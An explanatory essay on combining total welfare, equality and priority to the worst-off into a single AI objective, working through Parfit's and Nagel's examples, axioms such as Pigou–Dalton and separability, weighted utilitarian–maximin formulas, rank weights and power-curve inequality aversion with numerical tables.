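# Combining total welfare, equality and priority to the worst-off in a single AI objective

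## The three principles and what combining them means

A combined objective is a rule for ranking outcomes in which total welfare, how equally people share it, and the welfare of the worst-off person can each change the ranking. The three come from rival views in ethics. Utilitarians care about total welfare. Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Welfare economists, who study how to compare states of society, have turned these views into formulas, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the formulas for systems whose decisions affect many people.

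The three principles often favor the same option, such as one that makes everybody better off and narrows the gaps between people. They can conflict when raising total welfare would make some people worse off or widen those gaps.

### Two children and five rules

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture of 1991, took up a case of this kind from Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines that he has two children, one healthy and the other suffering from a painful condition. If the family moves to the city, the second child can get special treatment. If it moves to a suburb, the first child will flourish, and the first child's gain from the suburb is larger than the second child's gain from the city. Parfit gave the case numbers, to which the last three columns add some arithmetic:

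| | First child | Second child | Total | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 9 | 16 |

The children's numbers are welfare levels, which measure how well one person's life (or the relevant share of it) goes, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Parfit also needed each unit to be an equal benefit at every point on the scale, so that someone who rises from 9 to 10 gains as much as someone who rises from 99 to 100. The units therefore can't be money, since the same sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and a utilitarian already counts that difference. Parfit warned that such figures suggest a precision that he believed does not exist even in principle, but a numerical objective has to use precise figures anyway.

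A social welfare function turns everyone's welfare levels in an outcome into one score, and the outcome with the higher score is better. Here w₁, w₂, … , w_N are the welfare levels of N people, and the same N people exist in every outcome.

Total utilitarianism scores an outcome by the sum:

T = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

That favours the suburb, 34 to 30.

Prioritarianism bends each person's level before adding:

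g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

Here g is a curve that always rises but keeps getting flatter (it is strictly increasing and strictly concave). If g is the square root, raising someone's welfare from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the score, while the same gain from 16 to 21 adds only about 0.58. Many curves have this shape, so prioritarianism is a family of rules, and different rules can rank the city and the suburb differently in Nagel's example. The square root gives the city 7.63 and the suburb 8.00, so the suburb, which is better for the healthy child, still scores higher. A more sharply bent curve, g(w) = −1/w, gives the city −0.150 and the suburb −0.151, so the city scores slightly higher. Parfit accepted that prioritarianism does not fix how much priority the worse off should get, and thought people would have to use their judgement.

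Egalitarianism, in Parfit's definition, is the view that it is "in itself bad if some people are worse off than others". To put this into a formula one has to choose a measure of inequality, and a simple choice is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people:

I = the sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all pairs

(Dividing I by N times T gives the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality.) Someone who cared only about equality would pick the outcome with the lowest I. With two children, the only gap is 10 in the city and 16 in the suburb, so that person would move the family to the city.

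Maximin scores an outcome by its lowest welfare level, min(w₁, … , w_N). *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field's methods, traces it to the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls. Here it favours the city, 10 to 9. Leximin breaks maximin's ties. It lists each outcome's levels from lowest to highest and favours the outcome with the higher number at the first place where the lists differ. The city's list is (10, 20) and the suburb's is (9, 25), so leximin also favours the city. If the second child were at 10 in both places, the two would tie under maximin, but leximin would favour the suburb because 25 is higher than 20.

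### Two reasons to help the worst-off

Pure equality, maximin, leximin and a strongly curved prioritarianism all imply that the family should move to the city, but for different reasons. Parfit spends much of his lecture distinguishing those reasons.

An egalitarian thinks helping the second child is good partly because it narrows the gap between that child and people who are better off. A prioritarian looks only at how low the second child's level is. Parfit compared this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. Likewise, on the priority view, benefits to a badly off person would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

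Another of his cases excludes the side effects of inequality, such as envy or domination, by supposing that two halves of the world's population do not know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. The average is higher in the unequal world (150), yet one may still think the equal world better. An egalitarian can explain this by saying that inequality is bad in itself, even between people who never meet. A prioritarian can say that the 45 units gained by people at 100 matter more than the 55 lost by people at 200. The two explanations differ most clearly when the gap closes only because the better-off lose something and nobody gains. Such cases are the source of the "levelling down" objection to egalitarianism.

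In many other cases, egalitarians and prioritarians rank outcomes the same way for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) reports a theorem that a wide class of rankings, including every prioritarian one, can be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. One way to build the measure is to find the equal level of welfare that would give the same prioritarian score as the actual outcome, then subtract the total at that level from the actual total. With g(w) = −1/w, the city is as good as both children at 13.33, which totals 26.67. Its actual total is 30, so its inequality is 3.33. The suburb is as good as both children at 13.24, which totals 26.47. Its actual total is 34, so its inequality is 7.53. Total welfare minus inequality therefore ranks the city above the suburb, just as the prioritarian score does.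 So the ranking a system follows may not reveal whether its designer cared about gaps or about low levels. However, this inequality measure depends on g and does not in general equal the sum of pairwise gaps I.

A definition of "worst-off" also needs a time span. Parfit distinguished people whose lives are worse as a whole from people who are worse off at the moment. He imagined a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. We would choose the treatment if we gave priority to people who are suffering now, but the holidays if we gave it to people whose lives are worse as a whole. Parfit set this complication aside by assuming that the two groups are the same people, which is not a safe assumption for a system that has information about people only at the moment of a request.

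The word "egalitarian" also means different things in different fields. In political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), it covers the whole school that makes equality the chief value of a just political system, including thinkers who care more about hierarchy and domination than about anyone's share of a good. Computer scientists often use it for something narrower and different. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), on distributing resources while protecting personal data, uses "egalitarian" to mean maximising the minimum. But maximin takes no account of gaps as such. It ranks (6, 6, 18) above (5, 5, 5) because 6 is more than 5, although the inequality I is 24 in the first and 0 in the second. It is closer to prioritarianism, as the limiting case in which priority to the worst-off becomes absolute. *When to Ask a Question*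 (2026), a study of when generative AI tools should query their users, has a single setting for aversion to inequality, which gives the plain sum at zero and maximin at infinity.

### Five conditions on a ranking

Economists and philosophers compare such rules by asking which general conditions they meet. Five matter most for combining the principles.

Strong Pareto requires that an outcome be better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. For three people, welfare levels of (10, 10, 12) must therefore rank above (10, 10, 10). Maximin violates this requirement because it compares only the worst-off, who have 10 in both outcomes, and so ranks the two equally. Pure equality does worse, since it ranks (10, 10, 10) higher.

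Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who gets which amount, so (2, 20, 20) and (20, 2, 20) are equally good. All five rules satisfy this requirement.

Pigou–Dalton, which bears the names of two economists, says that moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person, without loss and narrowing their gap, is an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example takes 3 units from the first of four people and gives them to the second, which turns (10, 2, 25, 5) into (7, 5, 25, 5). Total utilitarianism fails, because the sum stays at 42. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about AI responses with an even smaller case. One response gives everybody a utility of 2, another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, and a sum cannot tell them apart. Multiplying the utilities can, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. (Ranking by the product is the same as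 ranking by the sum of logarithms, so it is a prioritarian rule too.)

Separability means that people unaffected by a choice do not influence how its options are ranked. If (6, 6, 4) ranks above (11, 3, 4), then (6, 6, 90) must rank above (11, 3, 90), because the third person's level is the same in both options. Pure equality violates separability. Suppose two people can both be at 10 or both at 5, and a third person's level is fixed. Pure equality favors putting the pair at 10 if the third person is at 10, but at 5 if the third person is at 5.

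Continuity requires that very small changes in welfare do not reverse a strict ranking. Leximin violates this requirement. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because the lowest levels are equal and the second-lowest level is higher in the first outcome. If everyone in the first outcome loses a thousandth of a unit, its lowest level drops to 0.999 and leximin ranks the second outcome higher.

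| Rule | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Prioritarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pure equality (lowest I) | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

(Maximin fails Pigou–Dalton because it ignores a transfer between two people who are both above the bottom, as from (1, 5, 9) to (1, 7, 7). It fails separability because raising someone from 2 to 3 counts for nothing if a bystander is at 1, and counts if the bystander is at 9.)

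According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any ranking that depends only on welfare, treats people anonymously, and satisfies Strong Pareto, Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity must be prioritarian. So it is no accident of selection that prioritarianism meets every condition in the table. A designer who wants gaps between people to count in a way that can't be captured by transforming each person's welfare separately and adding the results must give up at least one of these conditions. Separability is the natural one to drop, because a gap always depends on someone else's welfare.

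### What it would mean for the principles to coexist

Suppose a system can bring about one of four outcomes for three people.

| Option | Levels | Total T | Lowest | Inequality I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| B | (2, 20, 20) | 42 | 2 | 36 |
| C | (7, 12, 17) | 36 | 7 | 20 |
| D | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Total welfare ranks B first and maximin ranks A first. Pure equality ranks A and D equally, even though everyone in D has half of what they would have in A, which is why hardly anyone defends equality as the only value. C lies between A and B in every column, so a rule based on a single column will never choose C when A and B are both available.

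Can total welfare, equality and concern for the worst-off coexist in one objective for these people? The question has three readings, with different answers.

Combining the principles might mean satisfying all of them fully, so that the chosen outcome is the best one by every principle. A and B are enough to rule this out, because B is better by total welfare, 42 to 30, and A is better by maximin, 10 to 2. No formula can fix this, because neither option is best by both principles. Full satisfaction is possible with some sets of options, but nobody can guarantee it in advance. For example, if only A and D are available, A has the higher total and the higher minimum, and ties with D on equality.

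A weaker demand is consistency, meaning that the principles together yield one ranking that covers every pair of outcomes and never runs in a circle. Any social welfare function meets this demand, because it gives each outcome a numerical score and numbers can always be ranked. Other ways of combining the principles may not. Suppose one outcome ranks above another whenever at least two of the three principles favor it, and compare (4, 14, 14), (6, 6, 18) and D. The first beats the second on total (32 to 30) and on equality (inequality of 20 against 24). The second beats D on total and on the lowest level. D beats the first on the lowest level (5 to 4) and on equality. Each comparison is decided by two principles to one, but the resulting ranking runs in a circle, so none of the three outcomes is best.

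However, an objective can be consistent and still ignore one of the principles. Total utilitarianism, for example, is consistent but gives no weight to equality. Each principle must therefore also have influence, meaning that dropping it would change the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes. Parfit's pluralist egalitarian, who gives weight to both equality and the sum of benefits, wants roughly this. Since the principles cannot all be fully satisfied, the remaining question is whether one objective can be consistent while giving each of them some influence, and what else it must give up to do so.

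### Why designers of AI systems need an answer

A parent in Nagel's position can weigh the considerations and decide without stating a rule, but an optimiser, a program that searches for the action with the best score, needs a defined score. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2014), Hibbard (2015) explains the problems that can arise without one. An agent whose preferences have gaps may have no way to decide between two actions, and an agent whose preferences run in a circle may find no action that it prefers to all the others.

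Hibbard also worked through three candidate objectives, anticipating much of the later discussion. His hypothetical system models every person and estimates the value, between 0 and 1, that each would assign to a possible future. He first took the average of these values. He then followed Rawls and used the minimum instead, but found that politically unrealistic, since no society helps only its least contented members. Using the minimum also causes a technical problem when the person with the lowest value is going to die. If the system scores the dead at zero, nothing it does for anyone else can raise the minimum. If it leaves the dead out of the count, it can raise the minimum by letting that person die. Hibbard settled on a compromise that passes each value through a rising, flattening curve and then averages the results. This is the prioritarian formula divided by the number of people,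 except that it uses people's own ratings of futures, which may not match how well their lives would go.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observed that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, fits more easily with moral theories that also maximise something, especially utilitarianism. The method used to build a system may therefore influence the choice of values before anyone has argued for them. Gabriel countered this influence with Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. He tentatively suggested that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and so lean towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles. A strong version would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off.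 Gabriel did not say which of the two kinds of principle they should prefer, or how much weight it should have against total welfare.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economists Korinek and Balwit (2022) introduced the social welfare function as a benchmark for AI that takes account of everyone it affects, with the utilitarian sum and the Rawlsian minimum as examples. They acknowledged that the benchmark presupposes a complete ranking of outcomes, which real societies mostly lack because their members disagree. They also noted that a lexicographic preference, in which a second criterion only breaks ties left by the first, cannot be expressed as a utility function. Leximin has this structure, but that is less of an obstacle for a system that maximises a number than it sounds. Hibbard pointed out that any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of outcomes does have a utility function,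 and a computer that records welfare to a fixed number of decimal places only ever faces such a set.

The choice is more pressing for a deployed system than for one parent because the system applies the same trade-off to everybody it serves, and it applies some trade-off whether or not its designers chose one. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models of that year hand out tasks to twelve recipients, counting each task received as welfare. They measured efficiency by the return on the cost of the work and fairness by one minus the Gini coefficient, and concluded that most of the models lean strongly utilitarian. But their figures suggest that the models did poorly on both measures. Every model distributed tasks less equally than random assignment did (at best 0.637 on the fairness scale, against 0.817), and none came near the return of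 a simple strategy that aimed for efficiency (at best 69, against 122). The models' allocations were therefore unequal without achieving most of the gain that might have justified the inequality. The recipients were smaller language models, so nobody's actual welfare was at stake.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it means reconciling what different people want, and that the usual training on pooled human ratings largely sidesteps this. They propose maximising a weighted sum of utilities subject to limits on how much harm any person or group may suffer. Maximin protection of the worst-off person is a special case of such a limit.

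## Adding weighted terms for the worst-off and for equality

The simplest way to let several things count is to add them up, with a weight on each. Parfit (1997), in a shortened version of his lecture, has Nagel's decision turn on the size of each child's benefit and on which child is worse off. Total welfare T captures the size of the benefits, and the lowest welfare level, min, captures how badly off the worst-off person is. Anyone who also minds inequality can subtract I, the sum of pairwise gaps. With a weight b on the lowest level and a weight c on inequality, neither of them negative, the objective is

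T + b·min − c·I

The total needs no weight of its own, because multiplying the whole score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking. So b and c set how much their terms count relative to total welfare. With b = 1, an extra unit for the worst-off person counts once in the total and again in the second term. With c = 0.1, narrowing the gap by ten units raises the score as much as adding one unit of total welfare. Arithmetic is enough to work out what a given pair of weights does, but which weights a designer should pick is a separate question.

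### What each weight does to the choice

The four outcomes from the earlier example get these scores:

| Option | Levels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10, 10) | 30 + 10b |
| B | (2, 20, 20) | 42 + 2b − 36c |
| C | (7, 12, 17) | 36 + 7b − 20c |
| D | (5, 5, 5) | 15 + 5b |

D scores below A at every setting, so the formula avoids pure equality's tie between the two, and D plays no further part.

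When c is 0, only the total and the worst-off person count. B scores highest while b is below 1.2. B and C tie at 44.4 when b is 1.2, and C then scores highest until b reaches 2, where A and C tie at 50. Above 2, A scores highest. As the weight on the worst-off person grows, the choice moves from the option with the largest total, to a compromise, to the option with the highest minimum.

If b stays at 0 and c grows instead, the choice jumps straight from B to A at c = 1/3, and C never wins. C beats B only when c is above 0.375, but A already beats C once c is above 0.3. The point halfway between A and B has a total of 36, a lowest level of 6 and inequality of 18. C has the same total and a better lowest level (7), but more inequality (20). The halfway point's score is the average of A's and B's, so C can win only if it scores higher than that point. This requires b to be more than 2c, so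 C cannot win while b is 0. This is a general weakness of weighted sums, which can pass over a compromise at every setting of the weights even though no other option beats it on every count.

When both weights are used, C wins if 5b + 16c is more than 6 and 3b + 20c is less than 6. The values of (b, c) that meet both conditions form a thin triangle with corners at (1.2, 0), (2, 0) and roughly (0.46, 0.23).

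| b | c | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 42 | 36 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 44 | 43 | B |
| 1.5 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 46.5 | C |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 48 | 57 | A |
| 0 | 0.1 | 30 | 38.4 | 34 | B |
| 0 | 0.35 | 30 | 29.4 | 29 | A |
| 1 | 0.1 | 40 | 40.4 | 41 | C |

In the last row, removing any one of the three terms would change the winner from C. Without the inequality term, B would beat C by 44 to 43. Without the worst-off term, B would beat C by 38.4 to 34. Without the total, which leaves min − 0.1·I, A would beat C by 10 to 5. So one objective can be consistent and still give all three principles influence. The margins are narrow, though. With b at 1, C wins only when c is between 0.0625 and 0.15.

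The example needs three people because with only two, the gap between them equals the total minus twice the lowest level. The inequality term then only shifts weight from the total to the minimum, and the formula becomes (1 − c)·T + (b + 2c)·min. In Nagel's case, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, the suburb scores 41.4 and the city 39, so the family moves to the suburb. With c = 0, the city wins only if b exceeds 4.

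### The same function as weights by rank

Call the lowest, middle and highest of three levels L, M and H. The gaps are M − L, H − L and H − M, which add up to 2H − 2L, so the middle level cancels out. Putting this into the formula gives

(L + M + H) + b·L − c·(2H − 2L) = (1 + b + 2c)·L + M + (1 − 2c)·H

The three-term objective is therefore a weighted sum of welfare levels, with each weight set by the level's rank. At b = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights from worst-off to best-off are 2.2, 1 and 0.8, and C scores 15.4 + 12 + 13.6 = 41, as before. A unit for the worst-off person is worth 2.75 units for the best-off. This ratio is easier to judge than b and c.

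For N people, the weight at place k from the bottom is 1 + c(N + 1 − 2k), and the lowest place gets an extra b. Economists call this kind of rule a generalised Gini ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as having fixed, positive weights that strictly decrease from the worst-off person upwards. With three or more people, c must therefore be above 0, since otherwise everyone above the bottom has the same weight. It must also be below 1/(N − 1), because above that the best-off person's weight is negative and the objective violates Strong Pareto. If b is 0 and c is 1/N, the score is total welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. With three people, that means c = 1/3, where A and B tie.

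One reason to use rank comes from earlier results cited in Sakamoto (2020), *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*. These results assume that welfare is fully comparable between people and that the ranking can't depend on where the welfare scale has its zero or how large its unit is, though prioritarian curves generally do depend on that. Under these assumptions, any rule that satisfies Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and a minimal demand for equity must be either leximin or a "weak utilitarian" rule, which follows the total whenever totals differ. A designer who wants a gradual compromise between the total and the worst-off, while keeping the other conditions, therefore has to give up separability. Sakamoto replaces it with rank-separability, which applies the same idea to places in the order instead of to named people, and this allows a class of rankings that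 satisfy Strong Pareto, anonymity and Pigou–Dalton.

### Why add the average and the minimum?

An objective could combine total welfare and the minimum in other ways, for example by multiplying them or by letting the rate of exchange between them vary with how rich everyone is. Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, give an argument for the simple weighted sum without an inequality term. They use average welfare instead of the total, but for a fixed group of N people, a weight of θ on the average and 1 − θ on the minimum gives the same ranking as T + b·min with b = N(1 − θ)/θ. For three people, b = 1 corresponds to θ = 3/4.

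Four axioms together imply that only the average and the minimum can affect the ranking, and a fifth makes the trade-off between them linear.

Three of the four conditions are familiar, or nearly so. The weak Suppes–Sen principle combines anonymity with a mild form of Pareto. If we list each outcome's levels from lowest to highest, an outcome is better when its list is higher at every place. Continuity is the condition from the table of five rules. Pigou–Dalton must take a weak form here, requiring only that a transfer to a worse-off person never makes things worse. The strict form would be inconsistent with the result, since a transfer between two people above the bottom changes neither the average nor the minimum.

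The unusual axiom is the composite transfer principle, which Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga (2020) spell out for incomes in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement*. It concerns a transfer from a person in the middle, where part goes to the worst-off person and the rest to someone better off than the donor, without changing anyone's rank. Bossert and colleagues count this as a reduction in inequality, and under the welfare version of the principle, it is an improvement. For example, C changes from (7, 12, 17) to (8, 9, 19) when the middle person loses 3, of which 1 goes to the worst-off person and 2 to the best-off.

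The principle does not limit how small the worst-off person's share may be. So the donor can lose 3 units while 2.99 go to the top and 0.01 to the bottom, and the change still counts as an improvement. As the bottom's share shrinks towards zero, continuity implies that a transfer from the middle to the top can't make things worse. Pigou–Dalton implies that a transfer back from the top to the middle can't make things worse either. So transfers among people above the bottom make no difference, and only the total of their welfare matters.

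Bossert and colleagues note that, for welfare, the principle follows from Strong Pareto and Hammond equity, the condition that a gain for a worse-off person outweighs a loss for a better-off one, whatever the amounts, provided their order stays the same. Hammond equity makes the gain at the bottom outweigh the middle person's loss, and Strong Pareto counts the gain at the top as a further improvement. Kamaga (2018) had already used an axiom of this kind in *When do utilitarianism and egalitarianism agree on evaluation* to help describe the comparisons on which utilitarianism and leximin agree. But Hammond equity is a very strong form of priority to the worst-off, and someone who finds it too strong will probably also object to taking 3 units from the middle person to give a hundredth of a unit to the person at the bottom and nearly all the rest to the person at the top. Bossert and colleagues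 concede that some of their axioms may seem controversial. They attribute this to the coarseness of the corresponding inequality measures, which they recommend mainly as stand-ins when data are limited.

An inequality term conflicts with the composite transfer principle. Suppose b = 1, c = 0.1 and welfare levels are (0, 10, 10). Transferring 4.5 from the middle person, with 0.5 going to the worst-off and 4 to the third person, lowers the score from 18 to 17.8. So the argument supports T + b·min, and anyone who accepts all of its axioms has a reason to leave out c·I. A designer who wants c above 0 has to reject the principle, which seems to me the more natural choice for someone who cares about gaps.

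The fifth axiom, cardinal full comparability, requires that the ranking stay the same if everybody's welfare level is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. Suppose that an outcome with average 1 and minimum 0 is as good as everyone being at θ. Multiplying every level by μ − m and then adding m gives an outcome with average μ and minimum m. By the axiom, this must be as good as everyone being at m + θ(μ − m), which equals θμ + (1 − θ)m. The choice of θ therefore determines the tradeoff between the average and the minimum in every case. Bossert and Kamaga also examine weaker versions of the axiom. If the ranking only has to stay the same under shifts, the priority of the worst-off person can vary with how far that person is below the average. If it only has to stay the same under multiplication, the priority can vary with the ratio of that person's level to the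 average.

Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, derive a mixed utilitarian–maximin function from a separate set of axioms and use it partly to explain how people actually choose. They account for a social version of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. A pattern of this type appears when numbers of people replace probabilities. Suppose that 100 people can all be at 10, or that 89 can be at 10, ten at 15 and one at 0. The totals are 1,000 and 1,040, but with a weight of b = 10 on the minimum, the equal outcome wins by 1,100 to 1,040. Now put the same 89 people at 0 in both options. The totals are 110 and 150, the minimum is 0 either way, and the option with ten people at 15 wins. A rule that adds people up one by one, with or without a prioritarian curve, can't switch like this, because the 89 people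 add the same amount to both options.

These choices suggest that people ordinarily give the minimum a separate weight, beyond what a sum can express, though they don't show that people are right to do so. Schneider and Kim also propose using their function to trade off surplus against inequality in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions and other allocations.

### Total welfare minus a single measure of inequality

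The Decomposition Theorem, which turned a prioritarian score into total welfare minus inequality in Nagel's case, also applies beyond prioritarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers any welfarist ranking (one that depends only on welfare, treats people anonymously and satisfies Strong Pareto) that also satisfies Pigou–Dalton and continuity.

As in Nagel's case, inequality is defined as the total minus N times e, where e is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual outcome. This works because it defines inequality as whatever makes the equation true. Continuity guarantees that e exists, and Strong Pareto guarantees that a higher e means a better outcome. Pigou–Dalton implies that e can't be above the average, because a series of transfers from better-off to worse-off people would bring everyone to the average, and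 each transfer is an improvement. So inequality is never negative.

For the weighted form, the measure is

N/(N + b) × [b·(average − min) + c·I]

At b = 1 and c = 0.1, this comes to 0 for A, 11.7 for B and 5.25 for C. Subtracting these from the totals gives 30, 30.3 and 30.75, so C still ranks first, with B second. The term for the worst-off person has become a second inequality term, the average minus the minimum, which Bossert and colleagues characterise as an inequality measure.

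### Do the views differ in verdicts or only in reasons?

Whether prioritarians and people who value both total welfare and equality disagree about which outcome is better depends on how inequality is measured. If it is measured as the sum of pairwise gaps, they sometimes disagree, because subtracting that sum from total welfare gives a ranking that violates separability, which prioritarian rankings satisfy. But total welfare minus inequality can reproduce any prioritarian ranking if the inequality measure is derived from that ranking's curve. The two groups then rank all outcomes the same way and differ only in their reasons for the ranking.

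Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, thinks the distinction between egalitarianism and prioritarianism matters less than philosophers assume. He argues that we should separate the reasons for a ranking from the ranking itself, and that a person can favor both equality and separability. Some egalitarians and some prioritarians may therefore have the same social preferences.

Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, holds that egalitarian value is not additively separable, and that egalitarians and prioritarians necessarily disagree in some cases. He describes two alternatives, G and H, where egalitarians must think G better and prioritarians must think them equally good. Such a pair can be built with two people and a fair coin. Under G, both people are at 10 if the coin lands heads and both at 20 if it lands tails. Under H, one is at 10 and the other at 20 either way, and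 the coin decides who gets which. Each person has the same prospects under G and H. A prioritarian who averages the total score over heads and tails gets g(10) + g(20) for both alternatives, where g is the priority-weighted value of one person's welfare. An egalitarian prefers G because it always leaves the two people equal, while H always leaves one worse off than the other.

This disagreement can arise even between two scores that rank all certain outcomes the same way. With g(w) = −1/w, both gambles have a prioritarian score of −0.15, but averaging the equivalent "total minus inequality" score gives 30 for G and 26.67 for H. The choice between these scores therefore affects a system's behavior only if it averages over chances.

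Fleurbaey could respond to the example by saying that nothing forces an egalitarian to average one score rather than the other. Still, a person who thinks gaps are bad in themselves has an obvious reason to prefer G, and it is hard to see what could outweigh that reason when everyone's own prospects are the same. Broome therefore seems to have the stronger argument about gambles. He also doubts whether prioritarianism is intelligible. The view does at least need a scale of welfare that doesn't already reflect how much each unit matters morally, because the curve g is meant to add that weighting.

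### Two ways to read the formula

Parfit divides pluralist egalitarians, who value both equality and the sum of benefits, into strong pluralists, who think levelling down is sometimes better on balance, and moderate pluralists, who think it never is. In the weighted form, the difference depends on the size of c. Suppose the best-off person in C drops from 17 to 12 and nobody gains. The total falls by 5 and inequality falls by 10, so the score changes by 10c − 5. The drop raises the score if c is above 0.5, which a strong pluralist may accept, and lowers it if c is below 0.5, as a moderate pluralist requires.

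Moderate pluralists still face the levelling down objection. At c = 0.1 the score falls by 4, but the inequality term improves by 1, so levelling down still makes things better in one respect. People who find that absurd will object to any positive c.

They might not object to the same function with weights by rank. In that version, the best-off person's loss of 5 has a weight of 0.8, so the function's value still falls by 4, but no term improves. Relative prioritarianism takes this version as the basic one. On this view, the welfare of the relatively worse-off counts for more in how good the whole outcome is, but inequality isn't bad in itself, and a person's welfare is no less good for that person because others have more. Similarly, if the weakest exam in a course counts double, a student with uneven results gets a lower final mark than one with the same average and even results, though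 nobody thinks unevenness is a fault in itself.

The new description doesn't change the ranking, but the different reasons for it commit people to different claims. Only someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that levelling down is good in any way.

Relative priority also differs from ordinary prioritarianism, including in its verdicts. For a prioritarian, raising someone from 10 to 20 adds the same amount to the score whether that person is the worst-off or the best-off. With the rank weights above, it adds 22 if the person stays at the bottom throughout and 8 if the person stays at the top. But rank weights ignore how badly off anyone is in absolute terms, so raising the worst-off person by one unit adds 2.2 whether everyone in the society is miserable or flourishing. Someone whose concern for the worst-off is really about misery will find this a serious defect and would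 do better with a prioritarian curve.

### A minimum across generations

The formula can also be applied to generations instead of individual people. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* combines a utilitarian sum over time with the welfare of the least advantaged generation. The criterion is meant to be sensitive to the present and the future, and strongly sensitive to the least advantaged. The paper applies it to a standard model of capital accumulation, in which each generation divides what it produces between consumption and investment for later generations.

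The optimisation itself sets the minimum standard of living in the solution. The same happens whenever a system maximises T + b·min. For each possible floor, the system can find the largest total that leaves nobody below it and add b times the floor, then choose the floor with the highest result. In the three-person example, a floor of 2 gives B, a floor of 7 gives C and a floor of 10 gives A, and the value of b determines which is chosen. The limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose also act as a floor, but someone has to set its height beforehand.

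In the growth model an optimal path exists, and the minimum is binding for some period, so the total could be higher if people in that period were allowed to be worse off. The economy then settles at a steady level that depends on its starting capital, whereas the textbook version of the model, which uses only a discounted sum, reaches the same level from any starting point. A poor economy can become rich later only if early generations consume less, and the weight on the minimum limits how much they have to give up.

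## Curves, thresholds and strict precedence as ways of combining

The objective T + b·min − c·I trades total welfare against the lowest level at a fixed rate. Designers who want the rate to vary can apply a curved function to each person's welfare, switch from one rule to another at a threshold, or let the weights depend on how well off everyone is. They can also set no rate and give one principle strict precedence over another.

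### Power curves

To use a prioritarian objective, a designer has to pick the curve g. The usual choice is the power family:

g(w) = w^(1−η) / (1−η), or log w when η = 1

The parameter η (eta), where η ≥ 0, is called inequality aversion. At η = 0 the objective is total welfare, and as η grows it approaches maximin. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) traces this family of objectives to Atkinson's 1970 index of income inequality. Engineers call the family α-fairness, as Chen and Hooker (2020) do in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*.

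The table gives e for each outcome in the running example, A (10, 10, 10), B (2, 20, 20) and C (7, 12, 17). If everyone had welfare e, the result would be as good as the actual outcome.

| η | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | B |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.9 | 11.6 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 9.3 | 11.3 | C |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 10.5 | C |
| 3 | 10 | 3.4 | 9.9 | A |

With the curve, the compromise, C, wins from about η = 0.57 to η = 2.78. C is much harder to reach with the additive form, which picked it only inside a thin triangle of weights.

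According to Chen and Hooker, a small gain for a person at level wᵢ offsets a loss (wⱼ/wᵢ)^η times as large for a person at level wⱼ. In B, where the levels are 2 and 20, one unit at the bottom is worth about 3 units at the top if η is 0.5, 10 if η is 1, and 1,000 if η is 3.

Because the rate depends on levels, concern about inequality fades as people become better off. Chen and Hooker object to equality measures such as the Gini coefficient because these measures can treat a transfer among millionaires like a transfer that helps the very poor. A power curve gives the transfer to the very poor more weight. At η = 1, moving one unit from a person at 12 to a person at 10 raises the score about 8,300 times as much as moving one unit from a person at 1,002 to a person at 1,000.

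The drawback is that a single number, η, controls everything, so a designer can't give gaps more importance without also changing the priority of the worst-off. Chen and Hooker also complain that η has no apparent meaning outside the formula, which makes it hard to choose a value for a given application.

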